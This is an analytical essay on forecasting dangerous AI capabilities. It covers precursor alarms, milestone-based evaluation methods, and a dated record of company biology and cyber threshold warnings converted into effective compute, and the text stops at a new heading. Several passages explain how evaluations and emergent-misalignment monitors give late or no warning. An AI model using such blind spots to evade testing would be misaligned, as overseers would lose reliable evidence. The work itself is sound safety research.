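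A lead time means little without a false-alarm rate. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) measured both in very small language models for induction, the ability to recognize a sequence that has appeared before and continue it the same way. Howe's alarm was based on a simpler internal mechanism that looks back at the previous token (a word or part of a word). Across 30 training runs that differed only in their random starting points, the alarm fired a median of 975 training steps before induction appeared, or about 15% of the run. An alarm based on the model's prediction error ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of notice.

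Howe then trained models on an artificial language in which the simpler mechanism was useful for another reason, and prevented induction from forming. The alarm fired falsely in all ten of those runs. Combining it with an early sign of the behaviour itself removed the false alarms and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps.

Frontier model developers can't easily copy this method. Howe points out that they train one model at a time and have no comparison runs in which the dangerous ability cannot appear, so they can't directly measure false alarms. Most of the abilities that worry them also have no known precursor of this kind.

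A low false-positive rate does not guarantee an early warning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a monitor for emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow data makes a model misbehave much more widely. The monitor had a false-positive rate of 2%. In the 24 runs where the alarm fired and the misbehaviour crossed the danger line, the alarm came before the misbehaviour in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in four, so the median lead time was zero.

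### Whether precursors come first

The lead-time formula needs *d* to be greater than zero, so a model must become able to pass the early-warning test before it becomes dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that developers can't count on this. They describe two ways for a warning to fail. In one, the precursor ability comes first, but the gap is smaller than expected and the model becomes dangerous before the next scheduled test. In the other, the precursor and the dangerous ability arrive together, perhaps because the same underlying improvement produced both. Then *d* is zero and the expected lead time is −1/(*kg*), which is negative however good the test schedule.

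They also warn that better elicitation could raise the precursor and the dangerous ability at once. In one of their examples, GPT-4 Turbo succeeded 5% of the time in a test of exploiting a common type of software flaw. With better tools, the same model succeeded 71% of the time on its first attempt and 100% when it had several attempts. If a developer had set an alert at 20% and a capability threshold at 60%, the new tools would have carried the model past both. A buffer can therefore disappear suddenly, but this example doesn't show that precursors and dangerous abilities usually appear together.

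Barnett and Thiergart think the problem is less serious for misuse than for AI systems that act against their developers' wishes. A developer that finds a dangerous biology skill after training can still hold the model back, provided nobody steals it. They worry that training a misaligned model and using it internally could already be harmful.

The opposing view is that some precursors must logically come first. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) defines precursory capabilities as the smaller abilities a model needs before it can have a more advanced one, borrowing from the event trees that engineers use in nuclear safety. For example, a model that can rob a bank vault must already have the skills the robbery requires. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) suggests standardising these abilities across developers and using them as "penultimate redlines".

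This argument establishes the order but not the size of the gap. A model must have every necessary component by the time it has the full ability, but it could gain the last component and the full ability on the same day. The argument also fails if there is another route to the same result. For example, a test for one skill in the vault robbery gives no warning about a model that talks a guard into opening the door.

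Researchers still disagree about how often AI abilities improve suddenly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives one example: models became much better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. It adds that researchers can't yet say whether new methods will make such jumps easier to forecast. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes research on whether precursors always appear before the abilities they are meant to signal as underdeveloped.

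### Measuring how close a failing model is

A developer could also skip the separate precursor and measure how close a model is to completing a task it still fails. Google DeepMind explored this in an early 2024 paper by Mary Phuong and colleagues. The company's *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described the work as a possible part of a future early warning system. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) later explained and tested two of the Phuong paper's methods.

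Evaluators using the milestone method split a task into ordered stages and start the agent at each stage as if it had already finished the earlier ones. They multiply the success rates to estimate the agent's chance of finishing the whole task. An agent that passes each of four stages 30% of the time has an estimated 0.8% chance, so testers would rarely see it succeed in a handful of complete attempts.

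The expert best-of-N method is for tasks where the agent gets stuck. The agent proposes and ranks several next steps, and an expert picks the first one that looks useful. A lower-ranked pick means the agent needed more help, so if the expert picks the option in position *i*, the method multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)).

Højmark and colleagues found that both methods underestimated the chance of success. They compared the milestone estimates for ten tasks with the agents' actual success rates. When an agent had to complete every milestone in order, the estimates were accurate for all but one task. When only the final answer counted, the actual rate fell outside the estimate's confidence interval for seven of the ten, because the agents had found other routes to the answer. The expert method did worse, and its estimates had little relation to the actual rates.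 It multiplies the estimated chance of success by at most one half at each step, so an agent whose first proposal was right ten times in a row would get an estimate of about 0.1%.

These two methods countered the argument that failing models give no warning, but their estimates were biased low, which is dangerous because it makes an alert fire late. In the lead-time formula, this has the same effect as a smaller *k*.

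Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, took models that did no better than chance on a task and fine-tuned them on examples of it. The fine-tuned models began to succeed at a smaller scale than ordinary ones, and more examples lowered that scale further. By measuring the shift for different amounts of data and extrapolating back to almost none, the researchers could predict the scale at which ordinary models would acquire the skill. In some cases they did so using models with a quarter of the necessary compute.

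That is direct evidence that a model can show signs of an ability before gaining it. But the four main benchmarks covered skills that larger models were already known to have. The method also needs examples of the task to train on, which would be dangerous to collect for biological weapons. A fourfold warning is smaller than the sixfold buffer that Anthropic and Google DeepMind originally planned.

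Even when an agent fails every attempt in a test, the result can give little assurance about real use. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones. It calculates how many attempts the agent could make in real use before we could no longer be 97.5% confident that its chance of finishing the whole task was at most 1%. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, the number is at least 169, but if the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, the number is only 10. Someone who uses a chatbot over several months to work through a laboratory procedure is probably closer to the second case, since a failed step rarely erases the earlier ones. Both figures also assume that the agent does no better in real use than in the test, which the test cannot check.

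## The dated record in months and model generations

Anthropic and OpenAI have each warned the public that a biology threshold was near and later publicly designated a model as having reached it. The time between warning and designation ranges from one month to twenty, and most of that spread comes from the choice of which statement to treat as the warning. Google DeepMind's cases are harder to date because, by late August 2026, the company had raised alerts in biology and cybersecurity but had not declared that any model had reached either threshold.

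### Biology warnings and what followed

Anthropic gave its clearest warning on 24 February 2025, when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, published with the model, places it far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold for Anthropic's standard ASL-2 protections. But testers had seen some uplift when people used the model on harmless stand-ins for weapons work, and Anthropic wrote that there was a "substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards".

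On 22 May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. It applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model needed it. The interval was 87 days, or 2.9 months.

That figure depends heavily on Anthropic's launch schedule. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company decided, after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to apply the stronger protections to its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them. The designation was therefore going to come on the day that model launched. If the launch had slipped by a month, the warning would have looked a month longer, although nobody would have foreseen anything sooner.

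OpenAI gave its warning a day after Anthropic, in the "on the cusp" sentence of the deep research system card, dated 25 February 2025. On 17 July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, and treated it as High in biology, also as a precaution. The interval was 142 days, or 4.7 months.

In between, on 18 June, OpenAI published its post on biology, which said more firmly that it expected upcoming models to reach High. It said o3, its strongest reasoning model at the time, was still below the threshold. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told reporters that OpenAI expected "some of the successors of our o3" to reach High, but the company gave no exact timeframe, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*. ChatGPT agent came out 29 days after the post.

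Google DeepMind's biology alert came on 1 August 2025. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) covers a version of Gemini 2.5 that works on several lines of reasoning at once. Google judged that the model knew enough about some stages of some weapons scenarios to count as reaching the alert threshold for CBRN uplift level 1. It said it needed more study to decide whether the model had reached the capability threshold itself, and added protections in the meantime.

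An alert should come while a model is still some distance below the threshold. Deep Think might already have passed the threshold when it set off the alert, in which case the public would have had no warning. In November 2025, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) stated that later analysis had confirmed Deep Think was below the threshold. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did not reach even the alert threshold, but Google had revised its definitions by then.

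### Cyber warnings and what followed

OpenAI's cyber record resembles its biology record. On 19 November 2025 it released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, and wrote in the system card that it expected models to cross the High cyber threshold in the near future. On 10 December it wrote in a post that it was planning as though each new model could reach High. The first model it treated as High in cyber was GPT-5.3-Codex, on 5 February 2026, again because it could not rule the level out. The lead time was 2.6 months from the system card, or 1.9 months from the post.

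In August 2026, about six months after the High designation, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical, the next level up, for its upcoming model Astra. Outsiders who had not expected this learned of the risk and the precautionary decision at the same time, so the interval between warning and decision was zero. A more attentive reader might have taken the February designation as notice to start worrying about Critical.

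Google DeepMind has the longest-running cyber alert. Its Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach the alert threshold for cyber uplift level 1, which covers help with high-impact cyberattacks. The technical report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), is dated 17 June 2025. Deep Think reached the same alert threshold in August, Gemini 3 Pro in November, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026). Each time, the company concluded that the model was below the capability threshold.

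On 26 August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) reported in a model card for a set of audio tools that its most capable models at that point, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash, had not reached any critical level or any of the lower tracked levels.

Anthropic has no comparable dates for cyber capabilities. It tests its models for hacking skills, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its 2025 policy listed cyber operations as an ability to keep investigating and set no threshold for it, so no model could be designated as reaching one.

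| Company and threshold | Warning | Designation | Interval (months) | Releases in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 | 19 September 2023: "real risk that the next generation of models could qualify" | 22 May 2025, Claude Opus 4 (precautionary) | 20.1 | Claude 2.1, Claude 3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its update, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | 24 February 2025: "substantial probability" for the next model | 22 May 2025, Claude Opus 4 (precautionary) | 2.9 | None |
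| OpenAI, biology High | 25 February 2025: "on the cusp" | 17 July 2025, ChatGPT agent (precautionary) | 4.7 | At least three, including GPT-4.5 and o3 |
| OpenAI, biology High | 18 June 2025: upcoming models expected to reach High | 17 July 2025, ChatGPT agent (precautionary) | 1.0 | None of its main models |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift 1 | 1 August 2025: alert threshold reached | None by 26 August 2026 | At least 12.8 | At least three, including Gemini 3 Pro |
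| OpenAI, cyber High | 19 November 2025: crossing expected in the near future | 5 February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex (precautionary) | 2.6 | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2-Codex |
| OpenAI, cyber High | 10 December 2025: planning as though each new model could reach High | 5 February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex (precautionary) | 1.9 | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2-Codex |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift 1 | 17 June 2025: alert threshold reached | None by 26 August 2026 | At least 14.3 | At least four, including Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |

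All the designations in the table are precautionary, so each interval ends on the day a company could no longer rule a threshold out.

### Choosing the warning date

The two Anthropic rows end on the same day, but one covers a period seven times as long as the other. The longer one starts with the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published when Claude 2 was its newest model. Anthropic judged that Claude 2 could give information related to catastrophic misuse, though mostly no better than what a search engine would find. Sometimes the information was hard to find elsewhere but too unreliable to be much use. Anthropic called it "unclear how much scale-up would be required" before a model posed a significant risk, and concluded that the next generation might already qualify for ASL-3.

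The warning did not come true for the next generation, because Anthropic kept Claude 3, released in March 2024, at ASL-2. But Anthropic also wrote in the same policy that the ASL-3 requirements might become relevant "in the next year or two", which means between September 2024 and September 2025. Opus 4 came out within that window, in the twentieth month. The forecast could therefore be called either a success or a false alarm, depending on whether it is judged by the time window or by the sentence about generations.

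Both readings are slightly unfair. A real risk may not materialise, so one generation that did not qualify doesn't refute the 2023 sentence. The target also changed. In 2023 a model could reach ASL-3 by making catastrophic misuse in any field substantially easier than search engines and textbooks did, or by showing early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. The 2025 designation concerned only CBRN-3, a narrower set of dangers than the 2023 sentence covered.

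Under its original framework, OpenAI rated o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, as Medium in biology because the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. Counting from that rating instead of February 2025 gives a lead time of 10.2 months. But the rating doesn't count as a warning here, because Medium did not indicate that High was close.

Picking the earliest statement relies on hindsight. Developers publish many cautious sentences about future models, so after a designation someone can always find an old one that fits. An outsider in September 2023 could not have known that a designation would follow this sentence in 20 months rather than 5 or 60. Scoring such sentences properly would require collecting all of them, including those that led to nothing, for the same reason that a test's lead time should be reported with its false-alarm rate.

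A stricter rule measures lead time from a developer's first statement that names a threshold and says upcoming models will probably reach it. Under this rule, the Anthropic case starts on 24 February 2025 and the OpenAI biology case on 25 February, when OpenAI wrote that it expected models to cross the threshold in the near future. Anthropic's 2023 policy does not qualify because Anthropic did not claim that a crossing was probable. This rule seems the most defensible, and it gives lead times of 2.9 months for the Anthropic case and 4.7 months for the OpenAI case.

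The rule suits people who read system cards. A health ministry is more likely to have heard about the June post, which OpenAI briefed to journalists and Axios reported under a headline calling the riskier models "imminent". That audience had one month's notice, and OpenAI planned to hold a biodefence summit with government researchers in the same month. Preparation that takes longer than a month, such as new rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA, would have had to start when the February sentence was published.

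### Cases without a designation

Google DeepMind's rows have no end date, so each gives only a minimum interval. By 26 August 2026, the biology alert was 12.8 months old and the cyber alert 14.3 months old. If the company designates a model later, the final interval will be longer, and if it never does, the interval has no end. Medical researchers treat patients who are still alive when a trial closes in the same way, keeping them in the analysis as having survived at least that long.

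Dropping the open cases would bias the record towards short intervals, because short ones finish first. Under the stricter rule for the warning date, the three finished cases took 2.6, 2.9 and 4.7 months, an average of 3.4. That average leaves out two open cases that had already lasted more than a year, and it can't include them because their final lengths are unknown.

The median of the five intervals is 4.7 months however the two open Google DeepMind cases turn out, because both are already longer than the three finished ones. But the median does depend on the choice of warning date. It falls to 2.9 months if each finished case starts from the latest warning in the table. If each starts from the earliest, Anthropic's interval rises to 20.1 months and the median becomes at least 12.8 months.

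Five cases from three companies are too few for any of these medians to predict the next case. The exercise is mainly useful for showing what the open cases can and can't change.

The biology alert may not belong in the list as an open case. Google later said it designates a model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" (critical capability level) when the evidence is inconclusive. If that was in effect what it did with Deep Think on 1 August 2025, the interval was zero, and the company reversed the designation by November. Counted this way, with the stricter warning dates for the other cases, the median would be 2.9 months instead of 4.7. It could also be argued that the alert expired when Gemini 3 Pro came in below it, which would make it a false alarm rather than a very long warning.

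In August 2025, a model reached CBRN uplift level 1 if it could significantly help an actor with few resources and substantially increase their ability to cause a mass-casualty event. The framework of 22 September 2025 replaced this with the definition based on expected harm, which Google called better calibrated to the real world. The August alert and the all-clear for Gemini 3 Pro therefore used different definitions, which could explain some of the difference between the two results.

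The cyber alert is simpler, because Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro met it under the new definitions too. But four models in a row have set it off, so the fourth alert added little to the first. Google's models have also become much better at its 12 hard hacking tasks. Deep Think solved 4 of them, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11.

A 14-month alert might mean that Google DeepMind set the alert early, which is desirable for a warning. It might also mean that the company has been slow to designate or that the threshold is high. The interval alone isn't enough to tell which.

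The next test of both cases was Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced on 30 September 2026. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company was withholding the model from the general public for the time being. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, assesses the critical levels for CBRN and cybersecurity separately. The announcement came 14.0 months after the biology alert and 15.4 months after the cyber alert. Each interval is final if Argon reached the corresponding threshold, and a new minimum if it did not.

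### What counts as a generation

Months are easier to count than model generations because "generation" has no standard definition. There are at least three ways to count generations: by version number, by public release, and by training run.

Model names are the easiest measure of generations to look up and the least reliable. Anthropic gave its warning in 2023, in the Claude 2 era, and made the designation two generations later, in the Claude 4 era. Claude 3, the generation between, did not qualify. OpenAI gave its cyber warning with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and made the designation with GPT-5.3-Codex. By the whole number in the name, no generations passed, although OpenAI released three models after the warning, up to and including the designated one.

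| Warning | By whole number in the name | By public release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 2 | 6 |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI biology, February 2025 | Unclear | At least 4 |
| OpenAI cyber, November 2025 | 0 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind biology, to August 2026 | At least 1 | At least 3 |
| Google DeepMind cyber, to August 2026 | At least 1 | At least 4 |

Each count includes the designated model, if there is one. The count for the OpenAI biology case is unclear from the names, because deep research ran on an early version of o3 and ChatGPT agent is a product name outside the model numbering.

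A model can also differ greatly from its predecessors without being named as a new generation. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think belongs to the same family as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google ran its full set of threshold tests on it because it differed exceptionally from the Pro models Google had tested before. Those tests led to the biology alert.

Counting releases avoids that problem, but most releases are irrelevant to the thresholds. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists seven cards published or updated between 26 August and 5 November 2026, including an audio family and Nano Banana 2.1, but these do not represent seven model generations. For the audio tools of 26 August, Google DeepMind relied on its threshold assessments of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash instead of repeating them, because it judged that the tools added no meaningful new abilities relevant to the thresholds.

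Counting training runs would come closest to what matters, because large gains in ability usually come from a new run. But companies rarely publish which models share one. Google says Gemini 3.1 Pro is based on Gemini 3 Pro and refers readers to the older model's card for the training data, which suggests that the two share much of their training. The newer model still scored 77.1% on a test of abstract reasoning puzzles, up from 31.1% for the older one, so later training on a shared base can evidently add a great deal.

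Even a single training run produces several versions of a model. Anthropic tested six snapshots of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from an early version with little fine-tuning to the final release. Some did better on the CBRN tests and others on cyber or on working autonomously. To decide the safety level, staff used the highest score that any snapshot achieved. This is cautious, but it means that the model a company assesses is partly a composite, and the company may never have released the version most dangerous for biology.

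For measuring warning, the most useful definition of a generation is probably a new model that the developer thought different enough to need its own full threshold assessment. This fits the purpose of the unit, which is to count chances to test. Deep Think would count as a generation, but the audio tools would not. The weakness of this definition is that the developer decides what needs assessing, so a company that tests less often appears to have fewer generations and therefore shorter warnings.

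### A mid-sized model's warning about a larger one

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Anthropic's mid-sized model. The model that the company designated three months later was an Opus, its largest class, and the previous Opus dated from March 2024. The warning about "our next model" therefore came true for a model that was both newer and larger than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Claude Sonnet 4 partly separates the two effects because Anthropic released it on the same day as Opus 4. It improved modestly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic wrote that it did not approach the ASL-3 thresholds. Opus 4 did substantially better on the CBRN tests, including tasks on obtaining viruses. If Anthropic had released only Sonnet 4 that May, the February warning would have looked premature.

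Within the Sonnet class, Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 29 September 2025. That was 7.1 months and two generations after the warning, counting Sonnet 4. The lead time from the same warning was 2.9 months and one generation if measured to the biggest model instead.

The first figure is the relevant one for safety, because a dangerous ability is just as dangerous whichever model has it first. The second is better for judging whether the tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet were well placed, because it leaves out a jump in size that those tests did not measure. Anthropic knew what it was planning to build and probably had the larger model in mind when it wrote the sentence, but an outsider reading it in February could not have known which model it meant.

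Counting releases can also overstate lead time. Suppose a company tests a very large model, finds it just short of a threshold, and then releases a series of smaller and cheaper models for a year. The warning would appear to give many generations of lead time, though none of those models had much chance of crossing the threshold. A count of generations is informative only if the models in it are at least as capable as the one that prompted the warning.

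### Faster releases in 2026

Google DeepMind released its strongest models roughly every three months in the second half of 2025 and early 2026: Deep Think in August, Gemini 3 Pro in November and Gemini 3.1 Pro in February. In autumn 2026, it announced two models only four weeks apart. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the first Gemini 4 model on 30 September and said it was rolling out soon. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced the next one on 28 October and called it the company's strongest model, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities.

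A warning of one generation therefore gave about three months' notice in 2025 and could give four weeks' in October 2026. OpenAI released models at a similar rate, with three in the 78 days between its November cyber warning and its February designation, or one every 26 days on average.

Releases have not sped up evenly, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, was still one of Google DeepMind's two most capable models in late August. For about half a year, a "next Pro model" warning would have given far more time than usual, and after that far less. When a developer promises one generation of notice, the amount of time depends on its product plans, which it may not know itself and is unlikely to publish.

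Short gaps between models also make small differences in dating matter more. Google announced Argon on 30 September, but *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), the company's account of its safety work, did not appear until 13 October. Any warning published that day about the next model, Carbon, would have given the public 15 days' notice, compared with 28 days counting from the announcement of Argon. A two-week difference roughly halves the interval here, but would have changed it by about a sixth in the Anthropic case of 2025.

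Slow tests fall behind when models are released quickly. Google's assessment of Gemini 3 Pro drew on early results from a laboratory trial in which novices used the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the results were already one generation out of date. If a new model had come out every month, the same trial's results would have been several generations behind.

### Internal use before release

The designation dates in the table are release dates, except for the alerts, which also appeared in documents published around a release. A company trains and tests a model, and often lets its own staff use it, before telling the public. Any danger from theft or misuse by insiders therefore starts once the model exists, before the date in the table.

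OpenAI says it runs its preparedness tests during the training of frontier models to check early and regularly what they can do. Anthropic also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet throughout training, and Google based its threshold decision for Gemini 3 Pro on tests of an earlier version similar to the final one. So all three companies have test results for a model before the public knows it exists.

If the designated model existed in nearly final form 30 days before its release, Anthropic's interval would shrink from 2.9 months to about 1.9, and OpenAI's February interval in biology from 4.7 to 3.7. OpenAI's June interval would disappear, because the post appeared only 29 days before ChatGPT agent's release. Thirty days is an assumption, but a company is unlikely to train, test and add new protections to such a model in less time. OpenAI probably already had a model in testing when it wrote on 18 June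 that it expected "upcoming" models to reach High.

The warnings also came later than the knowledge behind them. Anthropic must have had its results on uplift before 24 February, since it discussed them with outside experts and then wrote them up. Inside the company, the warning and the danger both start earlier, and the interval between them may hardly change. The public gets less warning, because it learns of the results only when they are published, while the danger starts at the earlier, internal date.

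In August 2026 OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra before releasing the model, which gave outsiders an unusually early date. But this hidden period could get longer, because in November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, and its strongest systems may now spend months inside the company. The pause protects the public from misuse by ordinary users, but it also means that release dates, the only ones outsiders can reliably observe, will fall further behind the dates on which the models acquired their abilities. An interval that ends at release will then look longer even though the public has had no more warning.

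## The record in effective compute

Lead time measured in calendar months or releases depends on when a company chooses to launch. Effective compute avoids that problem in principle, because it measures how much the models themselves have grown. At the best current estimate of its growth rate, Anthropic's warning of February 2025 gave a lead of about 1.7 times in effective compute and OpenAI's about 2.5 times, well short of the sixfold buffer that Anthropic once aimed for. Those figures come from an industry-wide trend. Neither company appears to have published the actual increase in effective compute between the model that prompted its warning and the model it designated.

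### How to estimate it

Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by an efficiency gain. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, defines this gain as the factor by which better methods and data cut the compute needed to reach the same ability. A developer knows the physical compute behind its own models but has to estimate the efficiency gain.

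The estimate needs a fixed test, and in 2023 Anthropic suggested using a model's error in predicting a set of test text. Suppose a developer trained four models with last year's methods, on 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of compute, and their errors were 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 and 1.7. This year it trains a model on 4 units with better methods and gets an error of 1.6. If last year's trend held, the old methods would have needed 16 units to reach 1.6. The new model's effective compute is therefore 16 units, and its efficiency gain is a factor of 4.

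Google DeepMind broadened the measure in 2024. It combined model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute into one number using scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's size, training and performance.

Neither company's policy argues at length for using effective compute instead of the calendar, but the reasons are fairly clear. Models improve with further training, and a developer that opens a new data centre may do a year's worth of scaling in a few months. Testing at every fourfold increase in effective compute would catch growth that testing every four months could miss. A developer also decides in advance how much compute a training run will use, so it can schedule tests during the run. Error on test text tends to fall smoothly as compute grows, which makes it easier to forecast than a date.

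Outside researchers have a harder job, because companies rarely publish how much compute they used. According to Epoch AI, an outsider needs an estimate of training compute, a measure of ability and a release date for each model in a dataset. Researchers then either pick a level of ability and plot how the compute needed to reach it falls over time, or fit a statistical model that relates compute, ability and time.

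Both methods can give badly wrong estimates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, a model from a rival company, and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to more than 200-million-fold in a year. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI article, dismisses that figure as an obvious outlier, but the comparison shows how little data there is behind each line. He also criticizes the statistical method. One of his own papers assumed that every company's methods were equally good at any given time, which he now calls clearly false. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, has argued that this assumption could have made the paper's estimate of progress as much as nine times too fast.

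### How fast it grows

Physical compute is the easier part of effective compute to measure. The compute used to train leading models grew by about seven orders of magnitude over a decade, or roughly fivefold a year. Growth has been less regular lately. Ho wrote in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 on less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it focused on later stages of training on a smaller model.

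Estimates of the efficiency gain have risen and become less precise. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8x a year. The confidence interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to 1.8x to 5.3x a year. With updated data, the study's interval widened to 1.5x to 64x a year.

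Two later estimates are similar to the first. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes Amodei's guess of about 4x a year and a separate group's estimate of around 3x. These estimates mostly concern pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

Ho's own best guess, which includes the later stages, is about 10x a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2x and 50x. He adds that his estimate might change from day to day. The main argument for fast progress is that several methods all suggest it, though each is weak.

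MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a still higher range of 16x to 60x a year for 2023 to 2025. The estimate is based on the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute, many of which were probably catching up with an earlier model. Followers have an advantage because they can train on a stronger model's output. In one early example that Epoch AI cites, a small model kept 97% of a larger one's abilities after training on 3% of the compute. This technique doesn't help a company that is already in front, so the MIRI range is a poor guide to how quickly a leading developer will reach a new threshold, but a better guide to how quickly other developers will follow.

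These rates cover efficiency alone. If physical compute stays flat, effective compute grows at the same rate, so 10x is a reasonable central figure for a period like 2025. If physical compute also grew fivefold a year, effective compute would grow 50x a year.

### From months to multiples and back

If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, then after *m* months it has grown by *g* to the power of *m*/12. Setting that equal to a multiple *x* and taking logarithms gives

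*m* = 12 × ln(*x*) / ln(*g*).

The table applies this formula to the two buffers from Anthropic's 2023 policy, the intended 6x and the guaranteed 1.5x. It then applies the formula in reverse to the two biology intervals, 2.9 months for Anthropic and 4.7 months for OpenAI.

| Growth per year | A 6x buffer lasts | A 1.5x margin lasts | 2.9 months equal | 4.7 months equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 31 months | 7 months | 1.2x | 1.3x |
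| 4x | 15.5 months | 3.5 months | 1.4x | 1.7x |
| 10x | 9.3 months | 2.1 months | 1.7x | 2.5x |
| 50x | 5.5 months | 1.2 months | 2.6x | 4.6x |

The first and last rows are the ends of Ho's range, across which a sixfold buffer lasts from less than half a year to more than two and a half years. This uncertainty is large for a quantity that companies once wrote into policy to one significant figure.

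The conclusion about the two intervals is more robust. In every row, effective compute grows less than sixfold in each interval. To grow sixfold in 2.9 months, it would have had to grow about 1,700-fold a year. To do so in 4.7 months, it would have had to grow nearly 100-fold a year, which is outside Ho's range but within the range of published estimates.

All of these numbers are illustrations. Anthropic had removed the sixfold buffer from its policy in October 2024 and OpenAI never had one, so neither company was aiming for sixfold at the time and the shortfall didn't break a commitment. The intervals also end at a precautionary designation, so the multiples describe how much growth the trend implies between a warning and a decision. The model may have crossed the threshold earlier, later or not at all.

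A bigger problem is that the trend averages over many models and companies, while a warning concerns one particular step between models. Anthropic's step was also to a larger model, from a Sonnet to an Opus. Suppose Opus 4 took four times as much physical compute to train as Claude 3.7 Sonnet (an invented number). Multiplied by 1.7 for better methods, the increase in effective compute would be about sevenfold, and a developer that had planned on a sixfold buffer would have exceeded it in less than three months.

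In 2025, Anthropic's policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements. By the same formula, a fourfold increase takes 7.2 months at 10x growth a year and 12 months at 4x. For a developer on the trend, the six-month rule would therefore usually have triggered an assessment first, and the compute rule would have mattered mainly for sudden jumps.

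### What the companies disclosed

Only Anthropic could state the actual difference in effective compute between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4. The documents it released with the two models describe how it trained them, how it chose their safety levels and how they performed on biology tests, but they do not give either model's effective compute or the ratio between the two.

Anthropic did publish such a comparison for the next step, from Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.1, an update released in August 2025. Its *System Card Addendum* (2025) describes the new model as not "notably more capable" than Opus 4, which means that the step was less than fourfold in effective compute. This sets an upper limit but doesn't give an estimate, since the step could have been 1.1x or 3.9x. The comparison also concerns a model released after the designation, when the ASL-3 protections were already in place.

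Outsiders can't easily fill the gap from the published biology scores, because the improvement from one model to the next varies by test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the Claude 4 models reports that Opus 4 did substantially better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on two long virology tasks. On 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 beat experts on 17 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat them on 18. On a set of creative biology questions, Opus 4 scored 0.45 against 0.41, well within the margin of error. A fourth test, on practical virology with images, was no longer informative because even Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above the human experts.

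Converting any of these scores to effective compute requires a line like the one in the invented example, which shows how the score rises when a developer adds compute and changes nothing else. Anthropic may have such lines for its own tests. If so, it could have used them in February 2025 to estimate what multiple of its effective compute Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have needed to reach a worrying score, and reported that multiple as the warning.

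Even less data is available for the other two companies. OpenAI doesn't seem to have given an effective compute figure for deep research and ChatGPT agent, the models at the start and end of its biology interval. Google DeepMind had raised alerts but had not designated any model by late August 2026, so it had no second model to compare.

### Why the unit has weakened

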